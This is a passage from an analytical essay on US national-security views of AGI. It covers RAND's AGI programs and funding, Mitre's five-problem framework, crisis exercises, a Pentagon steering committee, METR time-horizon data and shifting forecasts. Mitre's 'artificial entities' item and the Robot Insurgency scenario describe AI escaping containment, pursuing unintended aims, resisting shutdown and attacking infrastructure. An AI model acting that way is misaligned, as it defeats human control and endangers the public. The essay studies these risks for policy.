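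The argument is also limited because it applies to any credible disaster that is large enough. Governments can't prepare for all of them, and to choose among them they need some idea of which are more likely.

RAND's program rests on the beliefs that AGI is possible on a timescale that matters and that it would matter a great deal. The JASON scientists would have disputed the first in 2017. On the second, Predd told The Trajectory, a podcast, that leaders should assume AGI will be transformational if it arrives. Someone who thinks armies will absorb AGI slowly, like most other inventions, could reject that assumption and with it much of the case for a special center. The program is evidence that its founders hold these two fairly modest beliefs, but not that they used to hold different ones. Mitre and Predd write that few people a decade ago expected AGI in their lifetimes, but they don't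 say whether they were among the doubters.

### Five hard problems

Mitre and Predd published their best-known paper in February 2025, and Mitre presented its argument to a Senate Armed Services subcommittee on 25 March. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) defined AGI as human-level or superhuman intelligence across a wide variety of cognitive tasks, and called its emergence "plausible". He asked the senators what the government would do if an AI company announced that its next model could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent of human programmers.

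1. Wonder weapons. AGI might suddenly give one country a decisive weapon. Mitre's example is a cyberattack so good at finding holes in an enemy's defenses that the enemy can't retaliate in kind.
2. Systemic shifts. AGI might change the balance of power as armies adopt it, by altering whether it pays to hide or to search, to have a few precise weapons or a mass of cheap ones, or to command from the center or let units decide. Here Mitre, like Paul Scharre, holds that adopting a technology has usually mattered more than inventing it.
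3. Empowered nonexperts. AGI might act as a "malicious mentor" that walks an amateur through making a dangerous weapon. Mitre concedes that knowing how to build a weapon is different from building one, but he thinks AI agents may help with some of the practical steps as well.
4. Artificial entities. An AGI might act with enough independence to count as an actor in world politics. It might get out of the system that contains it, pursue aims its designers did not intend and, in the extreme case, resist attempts to turn it off.
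5. Instability. The race to build AGI might itself cause a war. Mitre thinks that what governments believe about AGI could become as important as the technology, because a country that expects its rival to gain a permanent lead may strike first.

Someone who doubts that AGI is near can still take much of this list seriously. Instability requires only that some government believes AGI is coming, and would be just as dangerous if that government were wrong. Matheny warned the Senate about AI and biological weapons in March 2023 without using the term AGI. Systemic shifts could come from AI well short of human level. The remaining two items, wonder weapons and artificial entities, seem to depend most on how capable AI becomes. The break-outs that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 were small examples of the kind of escape Mitre had in mind.

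Mitre's advice to the government was correspondingly modest. In remarks that accompany the testimony, he recommended that security officials learn what the technology can do, since private companies are developing it, and give operators enough computing power to experiment with it. He also wanted plans ready for contingencies such as a loss of control or a Chinese breakthrough.

In a talk summarized in NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), Mitre stressed that progress on one of the five problems could make another worse, which is part of why they are hard. His own advice is an example. In the remarks that accompany the testimony, he urged the government to look for military uses of AI that could give it a large advantage, including "potential pathways to a wonder weapon". Finding such a weapon first is one way to address the danger that a rival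 might. But a rival that learned of the search would have more reason to fear a first strike, and perhaps to launch one, which would increase instability.

### What happens in a "Day After AGI" exercise

RAND also runs crisis exercises adapted from an older RAND format. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four runs of one exercise, Robot Insurgency, held over two months beginning in spring 2025.

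Each exercise takes two hours and requires no preparation. Ten to sixteen people play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. A facilitator plays the national security adviser. The players represent the interests of their assigned departments but needn't imitate anyone who has held the job. The scenario is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like the present.

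In the first turn, an expert briefs the players on a cyberattack that has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. It has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, and other countries report similar attacks. Nobody knows who is responsible, but the players have to advise the president on how to respond. Their options include military action against suspected states and shutting down digital systems. They also discuss how to prevent another attack.

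The second turn takes place a week later. The players learn that the attackers are uncontrolled AI agents that have spread through computer networks around the world and begun to take over factories. The agents don't communicate and their motives are unknown. The players reconsider their earlier advice and recommend what to do next. In some runs they then discuss what the government could have done beforehand.

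The players' advice depended heavily on whom they blamed for the attack. If they blamed China, they considered it an act of war and wanted to head off Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they blamed a rogue AI, they thought the United States and China would have to work together quickly to lock down networks. They saw these responses as mutually exclusive, because the United States could hardly mobilize against China near Taiwan while asking it for close cooperation. Blaming the wrong party in the first week, though an understandable mistake, could therefore ruin the response needed in the second week.

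Players looked for measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centers that might be compromised. They thought the government was poor at shutting down particular machines and would need help from the companies that make them. They wanted a way to analyze an unfamiliar AI model quickly, backups for essential services, and a private channel to Beijing set up before any crisis. Their ideas for striking back at the AI ranged from cutting off one infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They couldn't agree on what to tell the public. Some wanted civilians to destroy dangerous machines, and others thought this would wreck equipment the country needed.

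These findings are useful for assessing preparedness, and they concern present weaknesses as much as AGI, but they give little evidence of what the players believed. Players learn in the second briefing that uncontrolled AI is to blame, so their answers show what they would do if that were true. Smith and colleagues report no estimates, from before or after the exercise, of how likely the players thought it was. The groups were also unusual. The four runs had 50 participants in total, of whom 17 were current or former officials and 33 were analysts from RAND or elsewhere. RAND chose officials partly for their work on AI or interest in it.

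RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* reports that the center has run hundreds of these simulations. With ten or more players each, they have probably had thousands of participants, counting repeat players each time. Asking players at the start, at the end and a year later how likely they thought AGI was would have produced the kind of record of changing views that security analysts lack.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of another scenario, Two Moonshots, which is more directly about AGI. In the first turn, American intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company says it has passed a performance threshold that amounts to AGI and asks for government support.

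The players first had to decide whether to believe either claim, and wanted the government to have the expertise to check. They often favored more investment and looser energy rules to help American companies, and discussed giving the companies access to sensitive or even classified data. They then disagreed about what AGI would do for the country that got it first. Those who expected a lasting advantage were more willing to recommend steps that would speed up American AI but might make a crisis with China more dangerous. Mitre had described this conflict between remedies. Players more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China. Players' estimates of how much time they had depended on how they defined AGI.

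So even in a room where everyone had accepted the scenario, people disagreed sharply about policy.

### Projects at other think tanks

In September 2025, RAND and Perry World House published a joint volume that brought in people from outside the usual AI circles. Its six contributors include James Fearon, a political scientist known for work on why states go to war, and Miles Brundage, who used to work on AGI readiness at OpenAI. Mitre and Predd were two of its five editors.

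CNAS now has an AI Policy Lab, whose name doesn't imply a view about AGI. The Institute for Security and Technology's AI Risk Barometer, which produced the 2026 survey of practitioners, studies other people's opinions and can do so without taking a position of its own. Of all these programs, RAND's makes the strongest institutional commitment to AGI as a subject, and its funding has drawn the most criticism.

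### Donors and new hires

The programs at RAND could have grown without any skeptics changing their minds, if donors who already worried about advanced AI paid for the work and RAND's new president already agreed with them.

Open Philanthropy funded two institutions led by Jason Matheny before RAND began its AGI initiative. The foundation, whose money comes mainly from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, gave $97 million between 2019 and 2021 to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, where Matheny was the founding director, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Matheny became RAND's president in July 2022, according to U.S. Congress' *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023). In April 2023 Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million to spend at Matheny's discretion, saying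 it was impressed with his past work. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023) lists another $10.5 million that October, two months before the AGI initiative began.

At least three more gifts followed, totaling $11 million. Matheny put $6 million of that into RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center, according to Open Philanthropy. Not all the money was for AGI. The latest gift, described in *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* (2025) by Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, paid for a training program and a center on China, among other things. The full total may be larger, since Grantable's *The Rand Corporation*, a profile compiled from tax filings, lists $39.3 million in grants from Good Ventures for 2023 and 2024 alone.

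RAND as a whole depends much more on the government. Federal agencies supplied about 71 percent of its $469.7 million in revenue in the 2025 fiscal year, according to RAND's *How We're Funded*. RAND started the AGI center on its own initiative, however, and pays for it with operating income and philanthropic gifts. Smith and colleagues list Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long funded work on the dangers of AI, among the donors behind their exercises. Philanthropy is also a growing part of RAND's income. Contributions rose from $32.7 million to $96.7 million in a year, according to RAND's *Consolidated Financial Statements*, which count many multi-year pledges as soon as donors make them and do not give a separate figure for AI.

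Critics have focused on RAND's influence over policy. In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND had helped write President Biden's executive order on AI while taking money from Open Philanthropy. RAND spokesperson Jeffrey Hiday replied that RAND exists to do research on "critical topics of the day" and share it, as quoted in DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023). The following September Senator Ted Cruz demanded documents from Jason Matheny, RAND's president, in a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). Much of the letter is a partisan argument about censorship, and Cruz was wrong to call Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of the AI companies. But Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, had been an early investor in Anthropic, and Matheny had served on the trust that helps oversee the company.

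The objection is mainly about which subjects RAND studies, and RAND itself says its topics are "largely driven by client and grantmaker requests". RAND's standing reply is that donors have "no influence over research findings or recommendations". That may well be true, but even if researchers at a donor-funded AGI center are free to reach their own conclusions, the center exists because of the donor.

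The objection is therefore a strong explanation of why RAND has an AGI center but a weaker criticism of the center's work. The Washington Examiner's article notes that donors often support people who already agree with them, in which case the money would have given more influence to a view Matheny already held. RAND also has not required its staff to share that view. Nidhi Kalra, who doubted in early 2024 that AI posed an irreversible threat, directs another center in the same division.

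### The Pentagon's steering committee

Senator Mike Rounds chaired the subcommittee that heard Mitre's testimony in March 2025. On 31 July he introduced a bill that would require the Pentagon to set up an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" (U.S. Senate, 2025). The testimony may have helped prompt the bill, although others were making the same case. Beall (2025), a former Pentagon AI official, had complained that May in a speech, *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, that many people in Washington were unaware that AGI might come soon or discounted the possibility. Beall wanted the country to prepare within about three years.

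Congress included a version of the bill in the annual defense act that became law in December 2025, but took AGI out of the committee's name. The text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) still mentions it repeatedly. The committee has six duties:

- write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI more advanced than any that exists, including AGI;
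- study which technologies could lead to AGI, from AI agents to computer chips modeled on the brain;
- assess where adversaries are heading, including whether they are pursuing AGI;
- work out how advanced AI would affect military networks and the commanders who use them;
- plan how the Pentagon can adopt such AI while people keep the ability to override it;
- analyze the threat from adversaries' advanced AI and develop defenses.

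The deputy defense secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs lead the committee, whose members include the second-ranking officers of the armed services. It must meet at least every three months, report to Congress by 31 January 2027, and disband at the end of that year. Lawfare points out that the act doesn't define AGI, so members could disagree about whether they are planning for software that helps their staffs or software that could replace them.

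The committee's senior membership gives AGI a place in the Pentagon's planning that it did not have in 2023. But Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) note in *The NDAA* that Congress gave the committee no staff or budget of its own, and warn that busy members could delegate the work and produce a report merely to satisfy Congress. The Pentagon had until 1 April 2026 to establish the committee. As of 30 June, there was no public sign that it had done so, though the law doesn't require an announcement. Senator Jim Banks had asked for a briefing in March.

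Some in Congress wanted to go further. A proposed amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) in June called for a dedicated "AGI Preparedness Initiative" in the Pentagon. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had different priorities, writing in a memo of 9 January, quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". His statement is consistent with expecting AGI soon, but also with thinking that AI is useful software the Pentagon is slow to buy.

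### What the federal actions of 2026 show

The government's treatment of AI companies is even weaker evidence of belief in AGI, because officials could worry about a model that finds weaknesses in computer systems without having a view about AGI. In the spring of 2026, newspapers reported that the White House was considering an order that would require the government to test and approve AI models before release. Encode, an advocacy group, noted that officials were then meeting companies about the cybersecurity dangers of Anthropic's Mythos and other models. Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser to President Trump, compared the idea of testing models before release to the approval of new drugs.

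The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group critical of the administration, says that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks reportedly talked Trump out of the order in May, and that a much softer version followed. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the final order in June asked for voluntary access to leading models up to 30 days before release and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Then on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July.

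Within about two months, the administration considered compulsory approval, settled for a voluntary scheme, and forced two models off the market for nineteen days. On 5 June, a week before the Commerce Department acted, the president had also told the defense and intelligence agencies in a memorandum to arrange rapid adoption of the most advanced models. Officials' expectations about AGI are unlikely to have changed that often. Lobbying, concern about cybersecurity and the wish to use the best models explain the sequence better. These decisions show that the government had come to regard some AI models as matters of national security, a large change in policy since 2023, but they do not show what officials thought about AGI.

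On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an order telling agencies to say "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). The force coordinates the government's dealings with AI companies and others, and has no budget or legal authority of its own. *'Super Intelligence'* (Croxton, 2026) describes the new wording as an attempt to rebrand AI with an existing technical term. The Pentagon renamed its chief AI office the Super Intelligence Office, but said that its mission and existing programs would stay the same (Military AI, *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'*, 2026). Because of this renaming, the sudden increase in official mentions of superintelligence in late 2026 is a poor measure of what officials believe.

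## Whether AGI is near: reasoning models, agents and the timeline dispute

In 2023 O'Shaughnessy doubted that AI was close to general intelligence because the recent trend might stop, data and computing would cost too much, and the systems were unreliable in ways that seemed to call for a new breakthrough. Part of this soon came true when training ever larger models to predict the next word began to bring smaller returns, as 80,000 Hours recounted in an early 2026 essay. But AI companies then found two other ways to turn computing power into better answers.

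### How reasoning models improved

Language models in 2023 learned mostly from existing text and answered questions almost immediately. Reasoning models, starting with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024, differ in both respects.

They get extra training through reinforcement learning, which works by trial and error:

1. The model makes a large number of attempts at a hard problem, usually in mathematics or programming.
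2. A computer checks whether each attempt reached the right answer.
3. The training process adjusts the model to make it more likely to do what it did in the successful attempts.

The model produces its own practice material and doesn't need human-written solutions to copy, so progress depends less on the supply of good human text, which O'Shaughnessy had expected to run short.

Reasoning models also spend longer on each question. Researchers call this inference scaling, where "inference" means running a trained model. 80,000 Hours, drawing on work by the philosopher Toby Ord, attributes more than two thirds of reasoning models' improvement to the extra thinking time and the rest to better reasoning.

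Even if making models bigger had stopped improving them much, companies could spend their money on other ways to improve them. According to 80,000 Hours, an index that combines many tests of AI ability shows the best available model improving twice as fast after April 2024 as before. Epoch AI, the research group that compiles the index, found the acceleration concentrated in programming and mathematics. A computer can check answers in both fields, so reinforcement learning works well there. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

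### Whether the gain comes only once

Skeptics soon based a new argument on the same facts. Companies could raise a model's thinking time from nothing to a minute, but going from one minute to a hundred for everyday questions would take more computer chips than the world has. The largest part of the improvement might therefore be impossible to repeat.

Reinforcement learning has a similar problem. A model may reason for hundreds of pages and learn only that its final answer was wrong, not where it made the mistake. Ord estimates that this training may be as little as one millionth as compute-efficient as next-word prediction was. Companies made large gains by scaling it up from almost nothing, but they lack the chips to scale it up another thousandfold.

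Both arguments are about cost, so they revive O'Shaughnessy's second premise in a more specific form. They also imply that progress should have slowed in 2026 if the gains of 2024 and 2025 came from a one-time increase in spending on thinking and practice.

The 80,000 Hours essay sets out this case and then questions it. Companies had scaled up next-word prediction, then training on human feedback, then reasoning. Each method ran into diminishing returns, but the overall trend continued because there was always another method. Three successes don't guarantee a fourth, and the essay calls this the "fundamental unknown". By the end of 2026, there was at least a measurement to compare with the prediction.

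### METR's time horizons

The measurement comes from METR, the evaluation group whose Mythos result had already come close to forecasters' end-of-year figure in May. A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced it in March 2025. They timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, mostly in software, had AI models attempt the same tasks, and worked out how each model's success rate fell as the tasks got longer. The usual curve has the form

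chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

The best model's horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a newer and harder set of tasks. That is about 4.75 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months.

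Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Their figure can differ from one based on a line between two points because they fitted a trend to many models, and because the two points here come from different tasks. By either figure, progress was much faster than in METR's original long-run trend, in which the horizon doubled about every seven months. At that rate, the horizon would have grown from one hour to about seven over 20 months.

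The slowdown many people expected for 2026 therefore did not happen on this kind of task. That is strong evidence against the one-time-gain argument as a forecast, but a chart of task lengths doesn't show how much each success cost. In 2025, according to 80,000 Hours, longer horizons had come with steeply rising bills, and some agents cost hundreds of dollars an hour to run, about as much as a human engineer.

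The chart has been very influential. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes Zhengdong Wang, an engineer at Google DeepMind, who called the benchmark "many people's first introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal". But the chart is easy to misread, and METR itself has given some of the clearest warnings about this.

### What a time horizon does not measure

A 27-hour horizon means that an AI agent has an even chance of finishing a task that would take a skilled person 27 hours. The agent usually finishes faster, so the figure is not the time it spends working alone. It also does not mean that an employer can hand over every shorter task. One of the measure's designers, writing for METR (2026) in January, pointed out that some jobs are worth automating only if the system succeeds at least 98 percent of the time.

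If b were 1, to take a value for illustration, the formula would give a model with a 27-hour horizon at 50 percent success a horizon of 6 hours and 45 minutes at 80 percent, and only 33 minutes at 98 percent. The last figure is especially uncertain, because METR says its task set is far too small to measure very high reliability. Measuring a 99 percent horizon would require around 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with almost no errors in the tasks themselves.

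The January note lists other limits:

- The estimates are imprecise. Claude Opus 4.5 had a measured horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from under 2 hours to over 20.
- Horizons vary between kinds of work. They were similar for mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to use a computer by looking at the screen.
- METR's tasks are self-contained and well defined. Most projects that take people months involve working with others, and METR had no tasks that required going back and forth with a person.

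Statisticians have since checked how much the conclusions depend on METR's methods. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so a tenfold jump from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This weakens comparisons with the earliest chatbots. It affects the trend since March 2025 less, because the best models had already passed 30 minutes by then.

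*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, including the attempts at which people failed. The doubling time always changed by less than 10 percent, but the horizons themselves could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. The chart is therefore stronger evidence that progress is fast than that AI can do 27 hours of work. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which has not been tested.

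The most serious criticism is that real work is messier than a test. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam compared METR-style time-horizon estimates with figures that OpenAI and Google had released about their own staff's use of AI. At 80 percent success, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same models, and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's numbers imply horizons of only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

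That gap is too large to explain by measurement error in the human times. Some of it may come from requests no model could fulfill, an objection Naam discusses. If a fifth of the tasks in a company's records were impossible, even a perfect model would barely reach 80 percent, and its measured horizon would be close to zero. Naam also had almost no data from Anthropic, which may be ahead. Still, the figures come from the companies' own offices, and they suggest that a system can solve very long problems and remain unreliable on short ones.

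### The Lawfare case against AGI by 2027

*AI Timelines and National Security*, published by Lawfare on 2 August 2024, offered security analysts technical reasons to doubt short timelines (Kannegieter, 2024). Trent Kannegieter was answering *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay by the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, who expected AGI as soon as 2027 and thought that the free world's survival depended on it. The article is unusually useful now because Kannegieter specified his evidence and published it a few weeks before the first reasoning model came out.

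Kannegieter thought that Aschenbrenner was assuming away four obstacles.

Models reasoned by matching patterns in their training data and had not learned the underlying rules. A model trained on "A is B" could not infer "B is A". GPT-4 got fewer than 10 percent of multiplications right once the numbers reached five digits. On a set of abstract puzzles called ARC, the best model scored 43 percent in July 2024, while the average person scored 84 percent.

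High-quality public text for training AI might run out around 2028, copyright lawsuits could remove some of it sooner, and AI-generated text could degrade the rest. Much expertise was also never written down. On this last point, Kannegieter quoted Wang, the engineer who later remarked on the influence of METR's chart.

Models hallucinated, or made things up, and nobody had a solution. Being right most of the time was not enough, because a research system that added a few made-up claims to each study and then built on them would soon be useless.

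Aschenbrenner expected large gains from "unhobbling" models by giving them tools and letting them work through problems in steps. Kannegieter replied that a model without common sense would choose the wrong steps.

Kannegieter thought AGI was possible but that the obstacles would take new tools and more time to overcome. The date mattered to Kannegieter because governments that believed AGI was close might, for example, nationalize AI companies or shut out foreign researchers. A ten-year delay would allow time for safety research and diplomacy.

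The commentary from The Dispatch that CNAS republished on 4 December 2025 says that nobody knows how to define AGI, whether it is possible, or whether people could control it. It says the term typically means performance at or above the level of human experts, and that such a system could in theory improve its own design, perhaps reaching superintelligence before anyone noticed. Unlike Kannegieter's doubts, these uncertainties don't make rapid progress seem less likely.

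### The obstacles two years later

Kannegieter's claim about reasoning proved the least accurate. In December 2024, less than five months after the article, OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5 percent on a version of the ARC puzzles, although it used an enormous amount of computing. In 2026 AI systems solved the Navier–Stokes problem and dozens of other prominent open problems in mathematics, which nobody could have done by looking up an answer. A policymaker who relied on Kannegieter's article to predict what the models could soon do would have been badly misled, even if one can still argue about whether they "really" reason.

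The objection to step-by-step work failed for the same reason. Kannegieter was right that telling a model to think in steps doesn't teach it which steps to take, but reinforcement learning did, at least in fields where a computer could check the results.

Kannegieter nearly foresaw where that limit would lie, noting near the end of the article that developers could not train most language models the way Google DeepMind trained AlphaGo, its program for playing the board game Go, because most tasks lack a clear win or loss. Mathematics and programming turned out to have one, and AI has made more progress on them than on the many tasks that don't. According to 80,000 Hours, the first reasoning models were much better at mathematics but no better at booking a flight or organizing an event, and companies later had to train agents on such tasks directly.

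METR's November 2026 update looked for the same weakness. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving at hard-to-score work, so the weakness is a lag, and nobody knows how long it will last.

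The shortage of data has not stopped progress, because models now generate much of their own practice material. But the argument about unwritten expertise still holds. A new employee picks up an office's habits in a few months, and 80,000 Hours saw little progress in 2025 toward models that learn on the job this way.

Hallucinations remain the best-supported of the proposed obstacles to AGI. Respondents to the 2026 practitioner survey who called language models "highly unreliable" shared Kannegieter's complaint, and Naam's figures also support it. Kannegieter thought that AI could not do research until someone solved the problem. Yet according to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, Anthropic reported that by August 2026 AI systems were completing 26 percent of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1 percent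 five months earlier. Unreliable systems can evidently be useful to researchers who can check the results or discard most of them, but a commander who has to act on an answer within minutes can do neither.

The first uncertainty in the Dispatch commentary remains, because people still disagree about what would count as AGI. Its remark about self-improvement is more dated. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was already speeding up AI development. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), summarizes METR's finding that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the increase. Self-improvement was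 therefore no longer only a theory, although people still ran the research and it was not the runaway process that the commentary described.

Kannegieter's main conclusion, that "AGI by 2027" was too optimistic, may still prove correct, since 2027 has not yet begun. Most of the reasons given for it have failed, but the forecast could come true for other reasons.

### Forecasts that moved back and forth

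Forecasters changed their dates repeatedly over these two years, which made it hard for anyone outside the field to know what the experts thought.

AGI forecasts moved toward earlier dates in early 2025, after OpenAI introduced its reasoning models o1 and o3. The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, published that April, described AI taking over AI research in 2027 and soon becoming superintelligent. US Vice President JD Vance appeared to refer to the scenario in an interview in May, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. The AI Futures Project thought the events would probably take longer than in the scenario, but this qualification received less attention.

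In the second half of 2025, expectations shifted back toward a later arrival of AGI. Reasoning models had not become good at everything, the arguments about one-time gains spread, and AI changed office work less than demonstrations had suggested. At the start of 2025, Metaculus forecasters expected a strong form of AGI in July 2031. About a year later, they expected it in November 2033. In January 2026, the Irish Examiner reported that Daniel Kokotajlo and his *AI 2027* co-authors now expected fully autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence around 2034. Malcolm Murray, who had worked on the International AI Safety Report, told the newspaper that many people were moving their dates back "as they realise how jagged AI performance is".

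That reversal lasted only a few months. On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, guessed that the best time horizon on software tasks would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By 5 March, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the guess already seemed "much too conservative", because a model released soon after it was made had reached about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is close to the January guess, though the November tasks were harder, so Cotra's revised view may have been right too. The episode still shows how easily a single noisy measurement can move an expert's forecast.

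The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo also brought his median forecast forward, from late 2029 to mid-2028. The forecast is for when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The practitioners whose median date for AGI was 2032 answered their survey shortly after this second shift.

A third, sharper shift followed METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had been a well-known doubter who said that models were becoming impressive at the predicted rate but useful much more slowly. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he wrote that earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away, but that he now expected it by 2030. AI's progress in fields with checkable answers had persuaded him that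 it would make similar progress in AI research.

Tom Davidson's *Updates from METR report* (2026) separated two conclusions that others had treated as one. He now expected AI to take over AI research much sooner, but raised his odds of a runaway acceleration after that by less. A doubling of speed rules out the view that a shortage of computing power would hold researchers back from the start, but a shortage could still begin to slow them later.

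There are reasons to be careful with this latest wave. METR said that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders who changed their dates were therefore relying heavily on METR's judgment. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who expects AI to advance very fast, complained in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) that many people were catching up with evidence they should have accepted months earlier, and that some were now overreacting. He put the chance of an AI that could take over AI research in 2027 at somewhat under half.

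For a security analyst, the size of these swings matters more than their number. The Metaculus date moved by a little over two years in 2025. The survey of AI researchers that Kannegieter had relied on gave a date as late as 2060 for an even chance that AI research would be automated. The experts' new dates were still in the early 2030s, though someone who heard in late 2025 that they were pushing back their timelines might have taken it as support for the skeptics of 2023.

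### Who was "seriously wrong"

On 19 November 2026, two weeks after METR's assessment, *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) appeared in Defense One, a news site for the American defense community. It reported that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as early as 2027. The article's web address includes the words "AI experts", which fits the date, since AI forecasters were publicly revising their views that month. The headline should therefore not count as a security analyst's change of mind, but it does show that news of the AI field's change of mind had reached readers who work on defense.

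The other people who revised their dates in these two years were also AI researchers, forecasters or technology writers. Security writers who addressed timing in 2026 mostly adopted a range of dates from them. In *Forecasting Factors That Will Either Hinder Or Accelerate AI Progress* (Defence Horizon Journal, 2026), Christopher Gettel starts from many experts' prediction that the technology will arrive by the end of the decade, and treats the speed of its widespread adoption as the debatable part. RAND declined to pick a date. Its 2026 paper on superintelligence, as summarized by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark in *Import AI 473* (2026), advises the United States to keep its options open because so much about the path is unknown.

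### Which doubts survive

O'Shaughnessy's first premise was that the trend might stop, but it continued over the next three years. A skeptic who still relies on that premise in 2026 needs to explain what will stop the trend and when.

The second premise is a possible reply to that, if its date is moved later. O'Shaughnessy thought that companies would find it hard to keep spending hundreds of millions of dollars more on training, but they did, and investors kept funding them. 80,000 Hours points out, however, that if spending keeps growing at its current rate, AI will be using a huge share of the world's chips, electricity and technical staff by about 2032, and a single model might cost a trillion dollars to train. If AGI hasn't arrived by then, and investors aren't convinced that it soon will, progress would probably slow. The cost argument is now a reason to expect AGI either within several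 years or considerably later.

One part of the third premise, that current methods could not produce difficult reasoning without a long wait for a breakthrough, is no longer tenable. The other part, that these methods cannot produce dependable systems, is still reasonable, but in a weaker form than in 2023, because unreliability has not prevented rapid progress or stopped AI systems from doing a large share of AI research.

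The people who defend that weaker belief in the most detail are outside the security field. Besides Naam, they include the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, who told MIT Technology Review, according to Newsroom America, that he was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks. Within the field, the belief is shared by some of the practitioners surveyed in 2026 and by those of Zweibelson's "boomers" who expect diminishing returns. Lindsay, the most outspoken named skeptic among security scholars, called *AI 2027* a "speculative smorgasbord" in 2025. He also wrote that the fears it captured were shared more widely among defense intellectuals, which suggests that he already saw himself arguing against many of his colleagues.

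## Whether AI companies' forecasts count as evidence

For most of this period, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which sell AI models, gave earlier dates for AGI than METR and the forecasters on Metaculus, who do not. A security analyst judging whether AGI is near has to decide how much weight to give the company heads' dates.

### What the company leaders predicted

In early 2023 OpenAI, Sam Altman's company, wrote that AGI might come soon or far in the future. By January 2025 Altman was "confident we know how to build AGI", TIME reported, and expected it to arrive during President Trump's term, which ends in January 2029. OpenAI defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", though Altman called AGI "a very sloppy term". Later in January 2025 he told excited fans to lower their expectations, after hints from OpenAI's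 staff had started rumors that the company already had AGI, according to Fortune (2025). In July 2026 he said that AGI was very close and that GPT-5.6 was near the threshold, according to 龙 in *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*.

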